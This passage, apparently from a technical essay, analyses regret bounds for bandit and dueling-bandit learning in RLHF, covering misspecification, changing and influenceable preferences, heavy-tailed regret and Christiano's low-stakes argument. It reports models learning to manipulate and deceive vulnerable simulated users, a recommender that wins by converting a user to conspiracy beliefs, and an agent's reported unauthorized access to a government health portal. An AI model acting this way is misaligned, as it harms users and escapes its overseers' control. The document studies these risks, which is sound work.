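All these results concern particular, often worst-case, problems, and a wrong model can still lead to good choices. Banerjee and Gopalan give an example with two arms in which the learner observes rewards directly. The true rewards are 20 and 3, but the learner assumes they are 3θ and θ, and no value of θ fits both. Fitting only the first arm's data gives θ of about 6.7, fitting only the second's gives 3, and fitting any mixture gives a value in between. The first arm ranks higher under all of these values, so a learner that acts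 on its fit always chooses correctly.

The error can exceed the gap between the arms. If the rewards are 20 and 18, the best possible fit is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2, but every fit still ranks the first arm higher.

Banerjee and Gopalan generalize this to the condition that the fitted model must rank the truly best arm first, whatever proportions of the arms the learner has sampled. If the condition holds with some margin, LinUCB has regret of order d√T, where d is the number of features. A simpler algorithm, which picks a random arm with probability 1/√t in round t and otherwise picks the arm its fitted model ranks first, has regret of order √T. Neither bound depends on the size of the misspecification. For linear models, it is enough to fit the model exactly to each set of d arms with linearly independent features and check that it always ranks the truly best arm first.

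The DPO example fails the condition, since the fit ranks Best first under some proportions of comparisons and Middle first under others. (With duels, failure takes at least three arms, because two arms have only one score difference and a single number can fit it exactly.)

The condition is a real answer to the claim that misspecification always ruins regret bounds, but it is of limited use as a safeguard. Checking it requires the true rewards, which the learner does not have. In a contextual problem it must hold in every context, so one common prompt on which the fit ranks the wrong response first is enough to make regret linear. The theorems are also for direct rewards, not duels. (A later section covers a related fragility, in which algorithms tuned for low average regret fail when rewards are noisier than they assume.)

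A correct ranking also does not guarantee zero KL-regularized regret, which depends on the sizes of the scores. If the help desk's model gave its original drafts scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, it would rank them correctly and its temperature-zero regret would be zero. At η = 1, its policy would still differ from π\* enough to add 0.067 of KL-regularized regret per reply, or 67,000 over a million replies.

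The condition also does not help when raters are misled. In the CUDA example, the raters rank hiding errors first, so the fitted scores do too, no matter what the learner samples.

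## When preferences change, or the learner changes them

Even if the model is correct and the raters judge well, people's preferences can change. A software update might make the help desk's best reply useless. Bandit theorists have good methods for tracking such drift. But customers may also change their minds because of the replies the learner sent them, and then it is unclear what the learner's regret should mean.

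### Zero regret with wrong answers half the time

Static regret compares the learner with the single arm that would have done best over the whole run. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives a simple case in which this measure fails. Arm A always beats arm B in the first half of the rounds and always loses to it in the second half. The learner offers A twice in every round.

The learner's regret against A is zero. Its regret against B, measured in probabilities, is −1/2 per round in the first half and +1/2 in the second, which also adds up to zero. The learner therefore has no static regret, although everyone in the second half gets an answer that would lose every duel against B.

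Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best arm of each round, a⋆_t:

dynamic regret = sum over t of [ P_t(a⋆_t beats a_t) + P_t(a⋆_t beats b_t) − 1 ] / 2

Here a_t and b_t are the arms compared in round t, and P_t gives the preference probabilities in that round. In the example, the dynamic regret is 1/2 in every round of the second half, or T/4 in total, which is 250,000 over a million rounds. (Kleine Buening and Saha write this as O(T/2), which is the same order.)

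GINOP could behave much like this learner, because once it is confident, it offers its top-ranked arm as both options and gets no evidence about whether that arm is still the best.

### How fast a learner can track drift

If a coin flip decided in each round which of the two arms wins, every learner would lose 1/4 per round on average, whatever it offered. A useful bound on dynamic regret must therefore depend on how much preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures. S is the number of times the preferences switch, and V is the total variation, which adds up the largest change in any preference probability from each round to the next. For K arms, their rates are

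√(SKT) and V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

and they prove matching lower bounds, up to logarithms.

The first rate is the regret of a learner that restarts after each switch. If the T rounds split into S equal stretches, each stretch adds about √(KT/S) regret, for a total of about √(SKT). The second rate comes from a learner that restarts every B rounds. Relearning adds about T√(K/B) regret in total, and relying on outdated duels adds up to about BV. Choosing B to minimize the sum gives the stated rate.

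Saha and Gupta's algorithm, like Saha and Gaillard's, runs two copies of a standard bandit method against each other. After every round, each copy gives all arms a small share of the total weight, so that an arm with a long losing record can recover quickly. But the algorithm needs to know S in advance to set its learning rate, and the bound rises to S√(KT) if S is unknown.

Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, removes this requirement. It drops arms that have lost too much over some stretch of rounds, brings all arms back for tests at random times, and starts over when no good arm remains. In its bound, S also counts only changes of the Condorcet winner. If two losing arms swapped places in every round while the same arm kept beating both, S would be about T by Saha and Gupta's count and zero by this one. However, the bound, K√(ST), grows faster with the number of arms K, as *Non-Stationary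 Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* points out.

The table gives the bounds for ten arms and a million rounds, without constants and logarithms, when every switch changes the winner.

| Switches | Saha and Gupta, S known | Saha and Gupta, S unknown | Kleine Buening and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 100 | 31,600 | 316,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 316,000 |
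| 100,000 | 1 million | 316 million | 3.2 million |

Regret in these units cannot exceed 1/2 per round, or 500,000 in total. With ten switches, the bound for known S limits average regret to 0.01 per round. With a switch every ten rounds, all three bounds exceed 500,000 and so guarantee nothing. Even the best of them reaches 500,000 at about 25,000 switches, or one every 40 rounds.

Counting switches gives too pessimistic a bound when preferences drift slowly. If every probability moves by at most one-millionth per round over a million rounds, S can be a million, but V is at most 1 and the second rate gives about 21,500.

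Many changes of winner also hardly matter, because the old winner remains nearly as good as the new one. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore define a significant shift, which occurs only when every arm has built up regret of at least √(K × the length of the stretch) over some stretch of rounds since the last such shift. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) prove that having a Condorcet winner in every round is not enough to make regret depend only on these shifts.

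The proof uses three arms and a coin flip in each round. On heads, arm 1 always beats arm 3, arm 1 is slightly favored over arm 2, and arm 2 is slightly favored over arm 3. On tails, all of this is reversed. No arm is ever more than slightly favored over arm 2, so no significant shift ever happens. But averaged over the coin flips, every duel is even, so the learner cannot discover which arm is safe. Always offering arm 2 would fail in an otherwise identical problem where another arm is the safe one. Every algorithm has regret of at least T/8 over T rounds on some problem of this kind. Over a million rounds that is at least 125,000, while always offering the safe arm would have led to regret of less than 1,000.

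A learner can track significant shifts if, in each round, the arms have an order and their margins stay within certain limits. When i ranks above j and j above k, i's margin over k must be at least as large as i's margin over j and j's margin over k, but no larger than their sum. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm then achieves a rate of √(KLT) for L significant shifts, without knowing L. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy both limits, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap in scores grows. The three-arm example violates the upper limit, because the margin between arms 1 and 3 is far larger than the sum of the other two margins.

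For language models, *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) lets the Bradley-Terry scores vary over time and adapts DPO by giving older comparisons exponentially less weight. If the weight falls by 1% per time step, a comparison from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a new one. This helps when preferences have changed, but it treats the latest preferences as the target regardless of what caused the change.

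### When the comparator changes the preferences too

Regret bounds for drifting preferences evaluate the comparator on the preferences that actually occurred. This comparison is fair if the preferences would have been the same whatever the learner did. If the learner's choices shaped them, the comparator's choices would have led to different preferences.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to deal with this. They let the loss in round t, f_t, depend on every action x up to that point. Compared with a fixed action y,

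ordinary regret = sum over t of [ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y) ]

policy regret = sum over t of [ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y) ]

Ordinary regret and policy regret both use the action y that makes the total largest. Ordinary regret replaces only the learner's current action with y and keeps its history, while policy regret replaces the past actions too, so the comparator faces the reactions it would have caused.

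Suppose an assistant deletes the only copy of a patient's records in round 1, which makes every later answer worthless. From round 2 onward, ordinary regret compares each answer with the best one available without the records. That answer is also worthless, so the later rounds add no regret, however many there are. Policy regret compares those rounds with how they would have gone if the assistant had kept the records.

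Arora and colleagues use the same structure to prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret in general. In their example, one first action makes the loss 1 in every later round, and any other first action makes it 0. A learner that starts with the bad action with probability p has zero ordinary regret but policy regret of about pT over T rounds. With ten actions, at least one has a probability of 0.1 or more of being chosen first. If that action is the bad one, the policy regret over a million rounds is at least about 100,000.

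The outlook improves if reactions depend only on the last m actions. The learner can then repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learn from the average loss of the batch. Earlier batches affect at most the first m rounds of each new one. If the original algorithm has regret √T, the policy regret is at most

√(τT) + mT/τ + τ

and with τ = T^(1/3) this grows as T^(2/3). For m = 5 and a million rounds, it is about 60,000. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, reaches a rate of √T with a matching lower bound, provided that the opponent's memory is bounded and its responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy. An extension covers memory that never ends but fades geometrically, which seems closer to how people respond to a recommendation.

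When preferences react to the learner, it also can't guarantee both optimal static regret and optimal dynamic regret. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) studies an adversary that makes an arm good while the learner is ignoring it, then makes it bad as soon as the learner tries it. With 100 changes in a million rounds, a learner that keeps static regret on the order of 1,000 must have dynamic regret on the order of 100,000, ten times the best achievable rate. If the adversary fixes all changes in advance and the learner knows how many there are, one algorithm can achieve both optimal rates.

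### Bandits whose arms affect one another

Recent bandit models describe the influence explicitly. In *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025), each choice of an arm changes every arm's later losses by a fixed amount. For example, showing one horror film may reduce a viewer's interest in all horror films, and then showing a comedy may restore it. Regret is measured against the best sequence of choices from the start.

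A single early mistake can then greatly increase the total loss. In Sato and Ito's two-arm example, the best plan is to choose arm 2 throughout. Choosing arm 1 in the first round raises arm 2's loss by 1/2 in every later round, whereas choosing arm 2 would have raised it by 1/4. The extra loss comes to about T/4 even if the learner chooses perfectly from then on. Since the learner has no information beforehand about which arm is harmful, every algorithm has at least linear regret on some such problem. A standard optimistic algorithm does much worse, with regret of nearly T², because it does not account for the fact that the arms it isn't choosing are also getting worse. Their algorithm has regret of order KT log T.

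Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, obtain sublinear regret by assuming that only the last m actions matter and that their effect has a known form. Repeating an item either tires people of it or increases their taste for it. The learner plans whole blocks of actions, and its regret against the best possible sequence grows as √T. An earlier analysis of the linear case gave T^(3/4). They also prove that a policy that always picks the currently best action can have linear regret, even if it knows the preference parameters exactly.

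Results for recommender systems also depend heavily on the benchmark and on how people respond. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022) proves that sublinear regret is impossible against some natural benchmarks when past choices alter later tastes. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) shows that a learner can still control its regret when, roughly, recent choices matter most and people come to like what is familiar.

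When repetition strengthens a taste, the best sequence in these models may first cultivate that taste and then satisfy it. The regret bound counts the new taste as a real benefit.

### A learner that lowers its regret by changing tastes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person's reward function as dependent on a state of mind that the system's actions can change. In one of their examples, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at +100, and he returns to his original views if the system stops showing them.

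Suppose also that the original Bob wants either science or music videos each day. The right kind is worth 10 to him and the wrong kind 0, and the learner cannot tell which he wants. Once he believes in conspiracies, both kinds are worth 0. One learner guesses between science and music, and another shows conspiracies every day. Over 1,000 days, their expected regret is as follows:

| Measure | Guessing | Conspiracies |
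|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret, by Bob's tastes each day | 5,000 | 110 |
| Policy regret, by Bob's tastes each day | 94,800 | 0 |
| Regret by Bob's original tastes | 5,000 | 110,000 |
| Regret by Bob's tastes as a believer | 100,000 | 0 |

The guessing learner loses 5 points a day on average. The other learner loses 110 on the first day and nothing afterward, because it has replaced tastes it could not predict with one it can always satisfy. Its dynamic regret stays at 110 however long it runs.

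Policy regret makes the problem worse. It correctly accounts for what would have happened under another policy, but it still adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time. By this measure, the best fixed policy is to show Bob conspiracies every day, for a total of 99,800, and the learner that left his views alone has a regret of 94,800.

Retraining on fresh feedback would not reveal a problem either. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that depend on the deployed policy. It notes that earlier methods retrain repeatedly and aim only for a stable policy, one that is optimal under the conditions it creates. Showing Bob conspiracies is stable, and so is never showing them. The paper instead seeks the policy with the highest reward after people have responded to it, but if the reward is Bob's ratings at the time, that policy still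 shows him conspiracies.

Language models can learn to exploit such incentives. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Good behavior toward 98% of users is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiments do not measure how often this happens to real people.

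### Whose preferences count

Once someone has specified how preferences respond to the learner and which preferences to count, we can prove whether sublinear regret is possible and how much regret an early mistake adds. We can also prove whether any policy is better than doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind a person might reach. Carroll and colleagues propose this last test to permit only clearly desirable influence. In their version of Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

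They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. If the objective uses a person's initial preferences and Bob is already a believer when training starts, the best policy keeps him one and restores his belief whenever he begins to doubt. Using final preferences gives the system a reason to manipulate Bob even if it acts only once. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some incentives, since converting Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third round. But it strengthens others, such as the incentive to use clickbait that attracts attention now and reduces trust later.

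The choice among these objectives is a moral judgment. A tutor might put a pupil through a miserable first lesson that leaves the pupil loving the subject. If the ratings were the same as in Bob's case, the equations would be too, yet most people would approve of the tutor. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

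Comparisons cannot settle this question, because they do not determine the absolute level of Bob's scores in each state of mind. Adding 1,000 points to every score Bob has as a believer would not change his choices, but it would greatly change the policy regret of a learner that never converted him.

Even plain drift requires a judgment about which preferences to follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Dynamic regret, as usually defined, scores the assistant against her latest request. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should ideally follow some changes in moral preference, such as those that come from working out one's views, and may ignore others. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system strongly aligned to people's past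 preferences becomes misaligned as their circumstances change.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes governing the influence itself, so that it stays within limits on manipulation and people's values develop in ways they would endorse on reflection. Influence is measured against a baseline policy, which depends on the context. For Bob, the baseline might be a feed without conspiracy videos. For a tutor, having no tutor would be a poor baseline, because a tutor with no more influence than that would be useless.

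## What a sum of losses hides: rare disasters and heavy tails

Regret can be misleading even when preferences never change, raters judge perfectly and the learner's model is correct. Because cumulative regret is a sum, it can be small relative to the number of rounds and still include errors that nobody would accept. The problem is most serious for catastrophic errors, which are single choices whose harm no later choice can repair.

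### Surviving a million rounds

Suppose a learner makes a catastrophic error with probability 1/√T in each round and otherwise chooses perfectly. If each error counts as a loss of 1, expected regret is T × 1/√T = √T, which is sublinear. Over a million rounds, the chance per round is 0.001 and the expected number of catastrophes is 1,000. The chance of avoiding them all is 0.999^1,000,000, or about e^(−1000). The first catastrophe will more likely than not occur before round 700.

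If each catastrophe destroys one patient's records, about 1,000 patients lose theirs, but a deployment that would end after a single catastrophe will almost certainly not last.

Slower-growing regret helps less than one might expect. The table assumes a loss of 1 per catastrophe, independent rounds and no other mistakes.

| Chance of catastrophe in round t | Growth of total regret | Expected catastrophes in a million rounds | Chance of none |
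|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 1,000 | e^(−1000) |
| 1/t, from round 2 | log T | 13.4 | one in a million |
| 1/t², from round 2 | stays below a fixed limit | 0.64 | 50% |
| 1/T² | goes to zero | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |

Logarithmic regret, which theorists regard as excellent, leaves a one-in-a-million chance of survival here. Even when total regret never exceeds 0.65, a catastrophe is as likely as not. When rounds are independent, the chance of survival is at most e^(−m), where m is the expected number of catastrophes, so m has to be far below 1 to make a catastrophe unlikely. The total itself goes to zero only in the last row, a property called subconstant regret that a later section covers.

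The chance of survival here depends heavily on whether the catastrophes are independent. If one run in 1,000 had a catastrophe in every round and the other runs had none, the expected total would still be 1,000, but the chance of survival would be 99.9% instead of practically zero.

Tests of current language models show that errors both compound and cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants four times. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind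 when all 16 answers had to be right.

If errors were independent, an average single-try accuracy of 96.9% would give about a 60% chance of 16 correct answers. The actual figure is higher because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. Across all 18 models tested, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. When errors cluster this way, more groups of answers have none, but asking again often doesn't help.

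These failure rates don't describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Miscounting coffee mugs in a picture is also harmless. But single-try accuracy, like regret per round, is an average, and models with the same 97% average can have quite different chances of completing a long series of tasks without a mistake.

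### When the largest loss is a million

A catastrophe should obviously count for more than an ordinary mistake. Suppose ordinary mistakes cost at most 1 and a catastrophe costs L = 10⁶. A bound for losses between 0 and L might then have the form

regret ≤ 10 · L · √T

where the 10 stands for constants and the number of arms. The average per round is at most 10L/√T, which falls below 1 only after T = 10¹⁴ rounds. An assistant that answers 100 million prompts a day would need about 2,700 years to get there. After a million rounds, the bound allows an average loss of 10,000 per round.

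The factor L comes from rescaling. An algorithm for losses between 0 and 1 can handle losses up to L by dividing them all by L, and converting back multiplies its regret by L. No algorithm can remove this dependence in general. If one of two unlabeled arms causes a loss of L and the other causes none, then in at least one of the two possible arrangements, a learner without further information has at least an even chance of choosing the harmful arm first, so its expected regret is at least L/2 after one round.

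The bound can be much smaller if disasters are known to be rare under every arm. If an arm causes a loss of 10⁶ once in a million uses, its average loss is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1,000. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) proves that finite variance is enough to get regret bounds of the same order as for light-tailed rewards. With the standard deviation in place of L, the illustrative bound becomes 10 · 1,000 · √T, and the bound on average regret per round falls below 1 after 10⁸ rounds, a million times sooner than with L.

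But this requires a limit on the variance of every arm, which rules out an arm that causes disasters often. According to results summarized in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026), a learner that doesn't know the limit cannot match the bounds available to one that does, unless some other assumption about the rewards replaces that knowledge.

### Bad and disastrous options look alike in a duel

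So far the learner has seen its losses, but in a duel it sees only which option a person preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option that scores 5 points below its rival wins about one duel in 149, and one that scores 10 points below wins about one in 22,000.

The option that is 5 points worse loses all of its first 100 duels about half the time, and the option that is 10 points worse almost always does. When both lose all 100, their records are identical. It takes about 450 straight defeats to conclude, with 95% confidence, that an option is more than 5 points worse, and about 66,000 to conclude that it is more than 10 points worse. Even a million straight defeats are only enough to conclude that the gap is more than about 12.7 points, and if the option is a response that harms whoever receives it, collecting that evidence means giving people the harmful response a million times.

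A learner can measure large gaps more efficiently by using intermediate responses. If eleven responses are spaced one point apart, the learner can estimate the full 10-point gap with a standard error of about 0.3 by running 500 duels between each neighboring pair, or 5,000 in total. In 5,000 direct duels between the best and worst responses, the worst would probably never win. The method works only if the Bradley-Terry model holds across the whole range and suitable intermediate responses exist, and a gap of a million points would take a million one-point steps.

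The scores also may not measure harm. They measure how reliably people choose one option over another. Almost everyone would prefer a letter that spells their name correctly to one that doesn't, and a safe drug dose to a lethal one. If one person in 1,000 picked the wrong option by accident in each case, the gap between the two options' scores would be 6.9 points in both.

Even if they do, very large gaps inflate the regret bounds. For a range of a million points, the constant κ in Ben Yahmed and colleagues' bound has more than 430,000 digits. Chen and colleagues' bound includes the seventh power of the range, which is 10⁴².

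### How an algorithm comes to abandon the best arm

Even if every loss is small and the learner observes it directly, a run can go badly wrong through bad luck. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study ordinary bandits, where each choice returns a numerical reward. They call an algorithm optimized if its expected regret grows with log T at the lowest rate that any reasonable algorithm can achieve. For most continuous reward distributions, including the normal distribution, they prove that every optimized algorithm has

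P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation holds on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

If two arms have normally distributed rewards with means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an optimized algorithm typically has regret of about 28 over a million rounds. But roughly one run in 100,000 has regret above 100,000. A company that ran a separate learner for each of 100,000 customers would expect about one such failure.

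The tail is also about as heavy as logarithmic expected regret allows. If it were much heavier, the rare failures alone would make expected regret grow faster than log T. Expected squared regret grows at least nearly in proportion to T, so low expected regret does not guarantee a similarly small spread.

Large regret almost always begins when the best arm's first few rewards happen to be poor, so the algorithm ranks it below the second-best arm and rarely tries it again. An optimized algorithm tries an apparently inferior arm only about log T times, so a run of bad luck of that length is enough to keep it from playing the best arm for most of the million rounds. The chance of such a run shrinks exponentially with its length, so for a run of about log T rewards, the chance is roughly a power of 1/T. Overrating a bad arm for that long is far less likely, because the algorithm keeps playing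 the arm, which would have to produce lucky rewards hundreds of thousands of times.

To calculate the exponent, Fan and Glynn imagine a second problem in which the best arm has a lower average reward z and really is the worse one. An optimized algorithm then plays that arm about log(T)/d(z, μ₂) times, where d is the KL divergence between the reward distributions and μ₂ is the average reward of the other arm. The chance that the true best arm, with average reward μ₁, produces rewards like these is about

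T^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂))

For normal rewards with means 1 and 0, the ratio in the exponent is 4 if z = −1 and about 1.23 if z = −9. It approaches 1 as z becomes more extreme, because worse early rewards make the algorithm stop choosing the better arm sooner. A failure can happen at any of these values of z, and the most likely way determines the tail, so the probability of regret proportional to T falls at the rate 1/T.

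*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) distinguishes heavy-tailed regret from the heavy-tailed rewards that Bubeck and colleagues study. When single rewards can be extreme, their averages are hard to estimate. In Fan and Glynn's main examples, extreme rewards are rare and the algorithm models the rewards correctly, but regret is still heavy-tailed because the algorithm explores so little.

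### Noisier rewards and dueling learners

The tail gets even heavier if rewards are noisier than the algorithm assumes. For two arms with normal rewards, the chance of regret above x becomes about x^(−v), where v is the assumed variance divided by the true one. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of regret above 100,000 rises from about one in 100,000 to about one in 300. Expected regret then grows nearly as fast as √T, so the logarithmic guarantee no longer holds.

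Correlated rewards have a similar effect. Suppose the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 68%. If successes are independent, the tail falls as x^(−1.41). Suppose instead that the best arm still succeeds 80% of the time overall, but 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure. Fan and Glynn calculate that the tail then falls more slowly, as x^(−0.61). A help desk could have this problem if an outage made many consecutive customers angry at whatever reply they received.

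The theorem is about ordinary bandits, and there seems to be no published version for duels. The closest case is a bandit with yes-or-no rewards, since a duel also has two possible outcomes. Its regret tail is lighter than 1/x but still falls as a power of x. For success rates of 80% and 70%, the exponent is log(0.2)/log(0.3), or about 1.34, and it approaches 1 as the two rates get closer. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, prove a matching upper bound for an optimized algorithm when rewards take a known, finite set of values.

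The same mechanism could plausibly affect duels, where a good arm that loses early may never get another trial. Existing bounds for duels limit this risk without showing how large it is. Saha and colleagues give a high-probability version of their adversarial algorithm, but the developer has to choose the permitted chance of failure, δ, in advance. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) proves that, with probability 1 − δ, all of its algorithm's confidence intervals are correct after a number of rounds that depends on δ. Fan and Glynn show that good expected regret forces the tail to be heavy in ordinary bandits, but these upper bounds do not establish the same for duels.

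### More exploration and lighter tails

Fan and Glynn propose a modified algorithm that increases exploration by a factor of 1 + b, which makes the chance of regret above x fall at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). Doubling exploration in the two-arm example raises typical regret from about 28 to about 55 and lowers the chance of regret above 100,000 from about one in 100,000 to about one in 10 billion. The algorithm also keeps expected regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can have a tail this light on every problem with a smaller increase in expected regret.

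Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, go further by giving up logarithmic regret. They prove that if a policy's regret grows more slowly than every power of T on each fixed problem, its chance of regret proportional to T cannot shrink exponentially in any power of T. Their own policy explores more at the start than standard methods do and less toward the end. Its expected regret is of order √(T log T) in the worst case for two arms, and for K arms the chance of regret above x is roughly at most

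exp(−c · x/√(KT))

for some constant c. With two arms, a million rounds and c = 1 for illustration, the chance of regret above 100,000 is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. They also prove that, for two arms, no policy with the best worst-case rate can make the chance of linear regret shrink at a faster exponential rate.

The regret of duels should be able to have a similarly light tail. In Saha and Gaillard's method, this regret is the average of the regrets of the two bandit algorithms that choose the arms. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe an existing algorithm for bounded rewards, EXP3-IX, whose chance of exceeding its usual regret by a large factor shrinks exponentially in that factor. If both algorithms were EXP3-IX, the regret of the duels would have the same tail, up to constants. Duels meet the bounded-reward condition because their outcomes are always 0 or 1.

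However, a light tail limits the total regret of a run, not the harm of any one choice. If each catastrophe counts as 1, a learner that causes 1,000 of them in a million rounds has regret of 1,000. That is typical for a policy with √T regret and far from the tail that these methods control. More exploration can also itself cause harm when some arms are dangerous. Fan and Glynn's modified algorithm first plays every arm once, then plays inferior arms more often than the original does.

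A few training methods for language models directly address poor results on individual prompts. In the experiments of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), methods that trained on a single sample did well on easy prompts but collapsed on the worst ones. The experiments measured this collapse by CVaR, the average outcome within the worst cases, which the section after next discusses.

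### Can a large enough loss value solve the problem?

A defender of regret can reply that these examples assign catastrophes too small a loss. By the definition of regret, if the loss from a catastrophe is a million times that of an ordinary mistake, a learner must indeed avoid catastrophes to keep its regret low. With L = 10⁶, an average regret of 0.001 per round implies at most one catastrophe per billion rounds, which may be acceptable if the loss value is right.

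But a bound has to guarantee that regret is so low, and the bound grows with L too. If total regret is at most 10L√T and each catastrophe adds L, the expected number of catastrophes is at most

10L√T / L = 10√T

The number of catastrophes the bound allows does not depend on the loss assigned to each one, because that value cancels. After a million rounds, the bound allows 10,000 catastrophes, whether each counts as a thousand or a trillion. At T = 10¹⁴, when average regret falls to 1, it allows 100 million. Reducing the average to 0.001 would take 10²⁰ rounds. A particular algorithm may do far better than its bound, but then the evidence for its safety has to come from something other than the bound.

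With duels, the learner also has to find out which responses should get the large loss. Comparisons can't establish a gap of a million points, since even a million straight defeats show only that the gap is above 12.7. And when a paper measures regret in probabilities, as *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) does, no single loss can exceed 1/2.

A developer could instead mark catastrophic responses by hand or with a classifier. Like the filters described in the section on online RLHF, this works only for harms the developer can recognize in advance.

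A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign the value. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Someone comparing two research summaries might well have preferred the one that drew on the non-public files, without knowing where the information came from.

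The known effects of the breach were not catastrophic. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, and Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, although investigations were continuing. The same behavior on a system that held patients' records could have done irreparable harm, so a reasonable loss value depends on whether one judges the result or the risk the agent took. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. Until then, the Australian officials responsible for the portal could not assign it a loss value.

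## When average performance is enough: the low-stakes argument

Regret is a much better criterion when no single decision can do serious harm. In 2021, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a situation as "low-stakes" if a handful of bad decisions would do little harm, so that only average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This definition excludes systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

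Christiano uses the low-stakes setting to isolate one part of the alignment problem, which is finding an objective worth training on. He argues that if the stakes are low and the objective is good, ordinary retraining will solve the rest of the problem. He does not claim that every use of AI is low-stakes.

### From small stakes to a regret bound

Suppose a system makes T decisions, y₁ to y_T. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system makes decision y in round t and behaves as an aligned system would in every later round. The stakes depend on ρ, the largest possible difference in U_t between two decisions, and on the latency k. A latency of k means the system can train on all data up to round t before it makes its decision in round t + k. The goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve.

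Unlike ordinary regret, this definition counts all of a decision's later effects in the round when the decision is made. In the earlier example of the deleted patient records, the whole loss therefore falls in the round of the deletion, and ρ must be at least as large as that loss.

Now let a_t be the aligned decision in round t. If the system chooses y_t and is aligned from then on, its next decision is a_(t+1). So U_t(y_t) and U_(t+1)(a_(t+1)) describe the same course of events and are equal on average. The total shortfall can therefore be split into rounds:

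U_1(a_1) − U_T(y_T) = sum over t of [ U_t(a_t) − U_t(y_t) ]

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the damage from a long deployment is a sum of one-round shortfalls, each at most ρ. Online training has to keep this sum small.

For convex losses there is a short proof that it does. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so a step downhill never points away from a better solution. Suppose the learner moves its parameters downhill after each round, with step size η, and let G be the steepest possible slope. Then for any fixed comparator,

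new squared distance ≤ old squared distance − 2η · shortfall + η²G²

where the distance is between the learner's parameters and the comparator's. If the squared distance starts at no more than D², adding up all the rounds limits the total shortfall to D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With η = D/(G√T), this equals DG√T. The product DG limits how much any loss can vary over the allowed range, so it plays the part of ρ.

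The proof does not assume that the inputs follow a fixed distribution, so distribution shift is not a separate problem. If a software update makes the help desk's replies obsolete, the learner recovers by retraining on the new complaints, and the regret bound already includes the poor replies it gives in the meantime.

But the proof needs a fixed comparator, because every distance is measured to the same point. One set of parameters therefore has to do well both before and after the update. A model that reads the software version in each complaint could do this, but one that doesn't see the version might not. Christiano's aligned model also changes over time, since it is supposed to match the learner's growing abilities. Christiano expects similar methods to handle a changing comparator, and would also accept a comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training.

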